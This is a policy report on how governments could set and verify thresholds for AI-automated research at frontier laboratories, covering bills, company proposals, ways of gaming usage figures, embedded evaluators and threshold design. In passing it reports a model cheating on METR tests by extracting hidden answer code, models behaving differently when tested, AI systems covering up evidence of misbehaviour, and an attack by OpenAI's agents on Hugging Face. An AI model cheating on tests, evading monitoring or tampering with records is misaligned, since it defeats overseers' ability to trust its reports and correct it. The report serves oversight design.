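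The bill would also give the government an unusually strong way to respond. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A high usage figure alone would not establish such a risk, but it could prompt an investigation that did.

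The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is closer to an alert about automated research. Fist and colleagues quote a clause that would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The clause sets no numerical threshold for this capability. The word "unprompted" could also make the clause very narrow, because researchers normally tell their agents what to work on. A laboratory might delegate half its research to agents and argue that the clause didn't apply because every task had begun with a prompt.

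Neither bill had become law by early September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Congress had not enacted any federal framework. Congress is due to adjourn in December, leaving little time to add a usage metric to either bill.

### Proposals for measuring automation

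OpenAI wants the law to require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Under its June blueprint for a federal framework, companies would share suitable measurements with CAISI, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. CAISI would develop the methods and use the results to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

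The blueprint doesn't specify which measurements companies would share, and it allows them to redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. A company might well consider its compute breakdown a trade secret. A usable rule would have to list the figures that companies cannot redact, at least in the version the agency receives.

The blueprint also proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before their public release. That would be too late for an alert about automated research, because a laboratory may have used a model internally for months by then. The periodic assessments could cover those months, since OpenAI wants them to include internal deployments. Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also calls for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose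 a level at which that should happen.

Anthropic has proposed three measurements for every frontier laboratory: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic intends to publish its own results regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow development.

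OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet use the same figures. OpenAI already uses Epoch AI's task list and Anthropic uses its own automation levels, so a common index could combine the two by giving an automation level for each task on the list. Both companies would need to change their methods only slightly, and a government could then see whether agents at one laboratory had moved from monitoring experiments to choosing them.

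Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish usage data, including the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones, how often people intervene in delegated work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But they recommend against making this disclosure mandatory, and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Their think tank is therefore asking for less regulation of usage reporting than OpenAI is.

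Voluntary publication could improve public understanding, but it is an unreliable basis for an alert because a company would be most tempted to stop publishing, or to change its method, just as its figures approached the threshold. As a partial substitute, Fist and colleagues propose placing CAISI staff inside the laboratories to follow major research projects and internal deployments. They want Congress to give CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and at least $84 million a year, which would pay for a staff of 184.

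### Objections and replies

Cost seems a weak objection for companies to raise against reporting agent-workdays and the capital share, because the data already exist and a laboratory that spends billions on compute can afford a few analysts. They may have a stronger case against reporting delegated work and compute labels that follow a job through chains of agents. A government could begin with the cheap metrics and request the expensive ones only from the largest laboratories. Lehane likewise wants frontier safety rules to apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier.

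Secrecy is a more serious concern, since rivals and foreign governments would like to know how the leading laboratories work. Fist and colleagues reply that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical trends already, and that the public interest in a company's automation outweighs its commercial interest in hiding it. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs. Their argument is convincing for the percentage of work delegated to AI, since nobody could learn how to build a better agent from that figure. It is less convincing for a detailed compute breakdown, which should go only to the agency.

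Publication might also intensify the race between companies. If one laboratory announces that agents lead 40% of its research, its competitors may hurry to catch up. OpenAI, however, expects companies without shared measurements to assume the worst about one another and compete harder. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. Confidential reporting avoids most of the pressure created by public announcements, but it does nothing to stop companies from assuming the worst about one another.

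A figure such as 26% looks far more precise than it is, but laboratories can reduce this problem by publishing a range. If a laboratory has three models grade the same tasks, and they find that agents lead 22%, 26% and 31% of the work, it should report all three results. With a trigger at 25%, the rule would also have to specify which result counts. If the consequence is only closer reporting, the highest is a sensible choice, because a false alarm would do little harm.

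The hardest objection to answer is that the agency may not know what to do with an alert. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new office would have 180 days to set up confidential reporting channels, according to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also have to review every incident and risk report, license outside verifiers, set disclosure requirements, collect fees and advise on emergency orders. An office this busy might file a usage alert without acting on it. That could be worse than having no alert, because the public would assume someone was monitoring the laboratories.

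More staff would help, but the agency also needs a written plan before the first alert arrives. The plan might give an analyst ten days to compare the figures with earlier reports, and require a visit to the laboratory within a month if the rise appeared real. It should also specify which official decides the next step. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are too drastic for most alerts, so the agency would need milder options, such as asking for weekly figures or a list of the decisions people still make. OpenAI recommends giving CAISI new responsibilities gradually, along with the people and money to carry them out. Routine usage reports would suit that approach, because the agency could learn to interpret them before it had to make an urgent decision.

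## How the figures can be gamed and checked

A usage figure reported to an agency may be misleading because companies define the same measure differently, because staff respond to internal incentives, or because the company deliberately misreports it, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Differences in definition explain discrepancies such as Google's 29% and 71% for the same four weeks, and they disappear when two people apply the same written rule to the same records. Distortions caused by staff incentives are harder to correct, because the records may accurately show agents running even though nobody needed their work. If a company misreports deliberately, its report should conflict with some other record, and an inspector may be able to find the conflict.

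In practice, a company may choose whichever reasonable definition keeps it below the threshold. The agency should therefore write the definition itself.

### When staff compete to use AI

In early 2026, several technology companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, which develops frontier models, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use, according to Fortune (2026). They used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Fortune (2026) reported that the top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, and that some employees left agents working for hours to raise their totals.

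Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken the leaderboard down voluntarily. Fortune (2026) later reported, citing the Financial Times, that Meta and Amazon had scrapped their internal tracking after employees set agents to work on useless tasks. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, eventually asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". So a laboratory can't prevent this kind of gaming just by promising that a metric won't affect performance reviews.

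Salesforce went further than rankings, giving engineers minimum spending targets for tokens and a desktop widget that showed their usage, updated every fifteen minutes, according to *Tokenmaxxing*, a newsletter article from Generative AI for Curious People. DORA, a research program on software development, sees some benefit in leaderboards because they get hesitant developers to try AI, but it recommends that companies focus on results instead.

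High spending then led companies to set limits. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and capped spending. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks reports of how companies like Meta and Uber responded are overstated, but it found that budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. To stretch their allowances, some employees moved work to Microsoft's Copilot, which their companies paid for separately. A count of tokens charged to the allowance would not have included that work.

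There is less evidence of such competition at the other frontier laboratories. Career Ahead's *Tech Workers Embrace ‘Tokenmaxxing’* describes a leaderboard at OpenAI on which one engineer reached 210 billion tokens in a week, but a careers website is not a strong source.

A few people could distort a laboratory's average. Suppose 1,000 researchers each use 3 agent-workdays per workday, for a total of 3,000. If 50 of them each leave 20 extra agents running 24 hours a day, they add 50 × 20 × 24 / 8 = 3,000 agent-workdays, and the average doubles to 6. The median stays at 3. If the laboratory reported both figures, the agency could see that a small group caused the rise, but not whether that group was doing useful work.

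### How a company could lower or raise each figure

| Metric | To lower it | To raise it |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of merged code | Let staff submit agents' code under their own names | Merge large amounts of trivial AI-written code |
| Share of work delegated | Add approval steps that staff click through, so that people seem to direct the work closely | Split delegated work into many small tasks |
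| Agents' share of research compute | Label agents' jobs as training or customer service | Credit agents with every job they touched |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Combine several agents into one, or count more staff as researchers | Leave agents running with nothing useful to do |
| Capital share | Leave out chips that a parent company pays for | Record the cost of serving customers as research |

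A laboratory could lower most of these figures by moving its most automated work to an affiliate or contractor, much as some bank customers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. If its researchers used 6,000 agent-workdays a day and it moved half of that work to a contractor, the laboratory would report 3,000, although the same agents would still be improving the same models. A rule should therefore count all agents that work on a laboratory's models, no matter who runs or pays for them.

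A subtler way to lower reported agent-hours is to combine agents. A laboratory could replace eight agents that each work for an hour with one program that sends the model eight requests at a time, and log one agent-hour instead of eight. The work would use about as many tokens as before, so tokens per agent-hour would rise about eightfold. An agency that received both token and agent-hour counts could notice the rise and ask the laboratory to explain it.

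Companies may want to overstate or understate their AI usage, depending on who will read the figure. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about what businesses can do with its products. This doesn't mean that OpenAI inflated the number, but a company that sells agents benefits from seeming to rely on them heavily. If a high number could bring government inspectors, the same company would have a reason to report a lower one. Figures that companies have volunteered are therefore a poor guide to how they would report under a trigger.

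### Compute that moves when one model is restricted

A figure can also fall sharply without any deception. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

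These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the chips before the restriction and a tenth after it, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to other models. Staff also described finding new uses for the chips.

A trigger that counted only compute for the most capable models would have shown activity falling by more than half. The data cover one week at one company and measure training runs, not researchers' use of agents. Work on the other models may also have been less valuable, so research could have slowed even though the chips stayed in use. But researchers could easily make a similar switch with agents, running them on a laboratory's previous model if a rule covered only its newest one.

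A laboratory trying to avoid an alert would produce the same pattern in its compute figures as one following a safety rule. The agency couldn't distinguish the two using those figures alone, so a trigger should cover every model used for research.

### Capability tests can mislead too

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A laboratory that wanted a low score could allow one attempt instead of ten, or withhold useful tools. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, because a model trained on the test tasks may reproduce memorized answers. Chan and colleagues note that some tests take their tasks from public sources such as the code-sharing website GitHub. A company can also run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a score may not reflect their ordinary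 work.

Even an honest outside evaluator may get very different scores from the same attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

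| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Above a 40-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Yes |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The 95% confidence interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. A capability trigger would need a rule for scoring cheating that is set before the test. Counting it as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but a model that finds an unexpected way around a restriction may be very capable.

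METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on its private information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

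Test scores are still easier to check than usage figures. An agency that doubts a score can ask someone else to test the same model on new tasks. Nobody can repeat a laboratory's past research to check how much it used AI, so a usage figure is only as reliable as the laboratory's records.

### Comparing logs with bills and power use

An agent's work appears in several separate records, including agent logs, token counts, and bills for chips and electricity. To hide a large amount of work, a laboratory would have to change several of these records consistently.

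Suppose a laboratory reports 10,000 agent-workdays for one day, which is 80,000 agent-hours. Past logs show that its agents use about 200,000 tokens an hour, so the agency expects the servers to have processed about 16 billion tokens for them. The servers processed 40 billion. Either the agents have started using far more tokens per hour, or the report is missing up to 15,000 agent-workdays. The agency can't tell which from this comparison alone, but it can ask the laboratory to account for the extra 24 billion tokens.

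Bills from cloud companies can reveal rented chips that the laboratory left out of its report, but chips rented by an affiliate might not appear on the laboratory's bills. Power use can show that chips were busy when the laboratory claimed they were idle. Neither record shows what the chips were doing, so they wouldn't show that a laboratory had labeled its agents' experiments as ordinary training.

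Agents might also alter the records. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. The risk of tampering is a reason to compare agent logs with records that agents can't edit, such as a supplier's copy of an invoice.

### Rating a sample of tasks again

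The share of delegated work depends on judgment, so matching records isn't enough to verify it. An outside reviewer could draw a random sample of tasks, read the original logs and rate each task without seeing the laboratory's rating. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because the laboratory could otherwise pick tasks that support its figure.

If the true share is p and the reviewer rates n tasks correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

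1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the reviewer checked 750 of the 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's 26% figure, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. A check of that size would easily reveal that a grader had turned a true 15% into 26%, but not whether the share was just above or below a 25% threshold. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the reviewer would have to rate about 7,400 tasks, which would take more than 1,200 hours at ten minutes each.

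The sample also has to come from a complete list of tasks. If one team plans its work in a system that the laboratory never searched, re-rating tasks from the other teams won't reveal the omission. Staff surveys could help, especially if an outside organization ran them, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory but come from an independent organization, can in principle see things that no report includes, such as a team using agents through an account that the company forgot to count. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. By late November, Anthropic had fulfilled much more of its promise than OpenAI had.

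On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work with desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, generally, the design of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance and cannot veto publication. METR may tell the public if it considers the redactions excessive.

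This is a change from earlier in the year. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic had a general veto over publication, although METR reports that Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. As recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with.

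Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less independent. It picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

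OpenAI announced four pilot assessments on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Organization | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
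| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behavior | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects as described would not check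 OpenAI's usage figures either.

The publication terms could also make it hard to expose a false figure. If an employee told Apollo's team that OpenAI's count omitted thousands of agents, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its working conditions as essential to the agreement.

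Time also limits outside checks. Three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory.

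Checking a usage figure is a limited task and may not require a full audit. It is similar in scope to a test METR reported in October, in which two outsiders spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also already given METR private information about how they used their models internally, for an earlier assessment, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

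### Audits and whistleblowers

An audit of a usage figure would be narrower than an embedded evaluation. The auditor would take the written definition, recalculate the figure from the laboratory's records and explain any difference. This should catch arithmetic errors, unannounced changes in method and jobs with the wrong label. It would miss work that never entered the records, and an auditor could approve a figure that is accurate but a poor measure of research.

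In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But no uniform rules govern such work, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between laboratories and evaluators, who also face possible conflicts of interest. An auditor that depends on a laboratory for its next contract has a reason not to upset it. The agency could avoid this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee charged to all frontier laboratories.

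Employees are the people most likely to expose deliberate misreporting. If a manager messaged a team to relabel its agents' jobs, an auditor would probably not see the message, but the team would. The team would also know if managers had moved a project to a contractor shortly before the reporting date. But whistleblowers may see only their own team's work, and they have to be willing to speak.

Events at OpenAI may have made that harder. In October it fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

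The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 may not help someone who discovers that a laboratory has reported delegating 20% of its work to AI when the true figure is 30%, because the error may not amount to a catastrophic danger. A reporting rule should therefore protect staff who tell the agency about a false or misleading figure, without requiring them to show that the error is dangerous.

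## Absolute levels, shares and rates of growth

The way a government expresses a threshold can set off an alert at the wrong company or in the wrong year, even if a laboratory's figures are accurate. An absolute threshold is an amount, such as 100,000 agent-workdays a day or a number of FLOP. A share threshold is a fraction of a laboratory's work, code or compute, such as 25% of research delegated to AI. A growth threshold is a change over a set period, such as a doubling in one quarter.

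Agent-workdays per human workday adjusts for the size of the laboratory, as a share does, but it has no ceiling. It rises as chips get cheaper and more plentiful, as an absolute amount does.

### Three invented laboratories

Suppose Alder is a small laboratory, and Birch and Cedar are large ones that train frontier models. Only Cedar's figures have changed since last quarter.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
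|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated | 90% | 25% | 10%, up from 5% |
| Agents running at once | 500 | 30,000 | 8,000, up from 4,000 |
| Alert at 10,000 agents | No | Yes | No |
| Alert at 50% delegated | Yes | No | No |
| Alert if the share doubles in a quarter | No | No | Yes |

Each alert goes off at a different laboratory, and moving the thresholds doesn't fully solve this. A share threshold of 20% would set off the alert at Birch, but any share threshold low enough to do that would also set it off at Alder. Any agent-count threshold low enough to set off the alert at Alder would also set it off at the other two laboratories.

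Birch probably matters most for the pace of frontier progress. It runs 60 times as many agents as Alder. If the agents are equally capable, Birch's do about 26 times as much work, even assuming that running so many in parallel makes each much less productive (an exponent of 0.8 in the earlier formula). Birch can also use what they discover in its next frontier model.

Alder may be speeding up far more than Birch relative to its own past. If agents are 30 times as fast at the work they take over, Alder's projects go 7.7 times as fast as before and Birch's only 1.3 times. But Alder's speedup accelerates the frontier only if its models are close to the frontier or if larger companies adopt its methods.

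A small company might become important. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, which The Decoder summarizes, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. To match 10,000 people, such a company's agents would have to do the work of 9,900. If an agent-workday is worth 8% of a researcher's day, as OpenAI's survey answers roughly imply, this would take about 124,000 agent-workdays a day, or about 41,000 agents running continuously. The company would therefore meet a threshold based on agents but not one based on staff numbers.

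Cedar may soon matter most. If its share kept doubling every quarter, it would pass Birch's 25% in about four months. Only the growth threshold gives a warning before then, though one doubling is weak evidence that another will follow.

### How a fixed amount ages

If compute keeps tripling every year, the rate Kwa reports, a laboratory that uses one-ninth of a fixed alert level today will reach that level in two years. The alert would go off even if agents' share of the laboratory's research compute stayed at 5% and the laboratory had not automated any more of its research.

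In general, the time until a growing laboratory reaches a fixed level is

years = log(threshold / current amount) / log(yearly growth factor).

A threshold based on the number of agents would become outdated sooner than one based on compute. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a laboratory could close a ninefold gap in about 17 months, and Alder would have as many agents as Birch has now in two years and eight months.

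An alert set off because a laboratory bought more chips, while its agents' share of compute stayed the same, is not entirely a false alarm. If total compute grows ninefold, the agents also get nine times as much, which may bring dangerous capabilities closer. But the alert would not help a government that set the level to detect a change in how laboratories work.

A FLOP level can also become too high. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Tenobrus, a METR staff member speaking personally, who believes that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. Suppose the compute needed for a given amount of research halves every year. After two years, a laboratory could do the research that the government had in mind when it set the level with a quarter of the compute. A fixed level could then cause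 needless alerts at companies that were merely growing and miss an efficient company.

### When the denominator grows

A share does not rise merely because a laboratory is growing overall. If a laboratory triples both its agents' compute and all its other research compute, the agents' share stays the same. But a share has a ceiling, which the AI share of code at Anthropic is already approaching, and it can fall even while agents do more work.

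Suppose agents direct 26 of Birch's 100 units of research compute, just above a 25% threshold. Birch then opens a data center that raises its total to 160 units, and most of the new units go to a training run that people launch. Agents now direct 36 units, 38% more than before, but their share has fallen to 22.5%. If the rule ended monthly reporting whenever the share dropped below 25%, the government would lose its best data while the agents' work was growing quickly.

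The delegated share can fall for a similar reason. If a laboratory hires a large team to study a new kind of chip, and people do nearly all of that work at first, the company-wide share drops even though nobody has taken work back from an agent. Reporting the amounts above and below the line along with the percentage would make both cases easy to recognize.

### Growth from a small base

Growth rates are least reliable when the starting figure is small. Raj says only that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February. If the share was 0.9%, it doubled about every five weeks to reach 26% in August. If it was 0.1%, it doubled about every three weeks. The difference between 0.1% and 0.9% matters little when judging how automated the company was, but it changes the growth rate a lot.

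Sampling adds more noise. Suppose Cedar rates 300 randomly chosen tasks each quarter and finds that agents led 15 of them in the first quarter and 30 in the next. The sampled share doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the true growth is about 1.1-fold to 3.6-fold. With 15,000 tasks each quarter, roughly the number used for Anthropic's index, the interval would be 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold. A growth threshold therefore needs a much larger sample than a share threshold, at least while the share is small.

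The growth rate can also fall while usage is still rising. Anthropic's merged code per contributor grew 2.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026 but only 1.4-fold in the second. An alert set to go off when this measure doubled within a quarter would have gone off in the first quarter but not in the second, when people and agents were merging more code than ever.

A laboratory can avoid a growth alert if its delegated share rises steadily. A share that rose by 40% every quarter would go from 5% to 74% in two years without doubling in any quarter. A share above 50% can't double, so a rule based on doubling would never apply to Alder.

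The choice of starting period also matters. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

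The choice of models also changed the result. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's estimate was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. A growth threshold has to specify the baseline period and which models count. Otherwise, a company and an evaluator could both follow the rule and still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

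### Indexing the level

A government can stop an absolute threshold from aging by indexing it, which means raising it in line with some measure of the industry's size:

threshold this year = original threshold × (industry compute this year / industry compute in the original year).

If industry compute triples, the threshold triples too, and a laboratory that grows at the average rate stays at one-ninth of it. The index should use measured rather than forecast growth. If the law assumed that compute would triple each year and it only doubled, the threshold would rise ninefold in two years while the laboratories' compute grew fourfold, so a laboratory that started at the threshold would fall to 44% of it.

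But full indexing could hide the growth in automated research that a government wants to know about. If every laboratory tripled its agents' compute each year, none would ever cross the indexed level, even though agents would be doing far more research.

Whether to index the threshold depends on its purpose. If it decides which companies are large enough to report, indexing makes sense, because the aim is to identify only the leading laboratories. If it marks an amount of automated research that the government considers risky, growth among competitors doesn't reduce the risk, and the government should raise the threshold only when it has evidence that the old one was too low.

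A simple rule would require reports from any company with at least a tenth of the largest laboratory's research compute. This threshold needs no estimate of industry growth, but a company could fall below it without shrinking if the largest laboratory grew very quickly. The rule could therefore require companies to keep reporting for two years after they fall below the threshold.

### Combining an amount with a share

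A rule can require both an amount and a share. If the alert requires at least 10,000 agents and at least 20% of work delegated, only Birch triggers it, because Alder has too few agents and Cedar meets neither condition. If Cedar's figures doubled again next quarter, it would reach 16,000 agents and 20%, and would trigger the alert too.

The government could instead use the amount to decide who reports, as existing AI laws do with company size or training compute, and the share to decide when to raise an alert. The amount can then be lower, because crossing it only means filling in a report. These are the results for the three laboratories:

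| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 10,000 agents and 20% delegated | No report | Alert | No report |
| Report from 5,000 agents, alert at 20% delegated | No report | Alert | Reports, no alert |
| The same, with a second alert if the share rises 5 points in a quarter | No report | Alert | Alert |

The second rule raises no more alerts than the first, but it gives the government Cedar's figures before Cedar becomes an urgent case. The third adds a growth condition measured in percentage points, which is less sensitive to a small base than a condition based on doubling. A rise from 40% to 45% would count, but a doubling from 0.5% to 1% would not. The size filter also makes the growth condition more reliable, because larger laboratories have more tasks to sample.

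All three rules leave out Alder. That seems acceptable as long as Alder's models are well behind the frontier, but the number of agents doesn't show whether they are. The government could also require reports from any company whose best model scores close to the leading ones on outside tests. Alder would then have to report if its 500 agents had enabled it to catch up.

### Adding up affiliates

An absolute threshold should apply to the total for all companies under common control. Otherwise Birch could split its research among four subsidiaries with 7,500 agents each, and none would reach 10,000.

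Shares need more care to combine, because averaging the percentages gives the wrong answer. Suppose a parent company owns one laboratory that does 1,000 hours of research a day and delegates 60% to AI agents, and another that does 3,000 hours and delegates 10%. Agents do 600 + 300 = 900 of the 4,000 hours, so the combined share is 22.5%, not the 35% that averaging the two percentages would give.

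Even the correct combined share doesn't show that one of the two laboratories has delegated most of its research to AI. A company could also lower its combined share by buying a less automated competitor. The share threshold should therefore apply both to the whole group and to each laboratory in it, while the threshold for the absolute amount should apply only to the group's total.

### Who sets the level, and on what evidence

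The laboratories have the best data for choosing a level, but they also have an interest in setting it high enough that they won't cross it. Altman has pointed out that the laboratories agreed under the White House accord to establish safety standards, so they could end up proposing the levels themselves. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, would set thresholds "based on careful analysis" of which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. This implies different levels for different activities. A government might accept a 90% share for monitoring training runs but want to know about a 10% share for deciding what to train.

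Few laboratories have published more than a year of comparable usage data. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) dates the start of the company's automation series to August 2025. Suppose four laboratories had each reported the same measure for four quarters, which is more data than any government has now. If none of the 16 figures crossed a proposed alert level, the level might be too high, or nothing worth an alert might have happened. Analysts couldn't tell which without knowing how much AI had sped up research in each case.

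A longer series would help less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* covers the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for that model to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. But thezvi notes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress then came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Similarly, nobody knows whether AI progress speeds up sharply when agents lead 30% of the work, or 60%, or only when they lead nearly all of it.

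Even close study of a single company requires judgment. To assess Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spend eleven weeks there and hold about fifteen interviews. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI's own effect would then be about 1.7-fold at METR's central estimate, which is below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, but about 2.4-fold at the top of the confidence interval. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

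An agency with so little evidence should use more than one level. It could set them at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of work delegated to AI, for example, and ask for slightly more at each. It might require monthly figures at 10% and a visit from its staff at 25%. Anthropic would have crossed two of these levels between February and August 2026. A mistake about any one level would do little harm, and the agency would learn what usually happens between them.

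The agency should also review the levels every year, since Chan and colleagues expect any set of automation metrics to need updating as people learn which effects matter most. The old levels should stay in force until the agency publishes new ones, so that a late review doesn't leave the country without a threshold. The agency should publish its reasons, along with a calculation of when each laboratory would have crossed the new levels in the past. This would show whether it raised a threshold because the evidence changed or because a company was about to cross it.

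## What reporting thresholds in other fields show

Governments already use reporting thresholds for cash, toxic chemicals, the ingredients of chemical weapons and large websites. Some of these rules are decades old, so there is evidence of how people react to a threshold and what happens to the reports.

| Regime | What counts | Level | Who reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports (United States) | Cash that one person moves in a day | More than $10,000 | Banks, casinos and money services businesses | The report enters a database that investigators can search |
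| Toxics Release Inventory (United States) | Pounds of a listed chemical at one plant in a year | More than 25,000 made or processed, or 10,000 otherwise used | Industrial plants | The government publishes the plant's releases |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (worldwide) | Amount of a chemical at one site in a year | From 1 kilogram to 200 tonnes, depending on the chemical | Chemical plants, through their governments | International inspectors may visit |
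| Digital Services Act (European Union) | Average monthly users | 45 million | Online platforms | The platform gets extra duties |

### Cash transactions over $10,000

When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, an American bank must send the customer's name, address and taxpayer number to FinCEN, an office in the US Treasury. A large deposit is legal. Most investigators use the reports to look up people they already suspect. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, examines how this system has worked since the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972.

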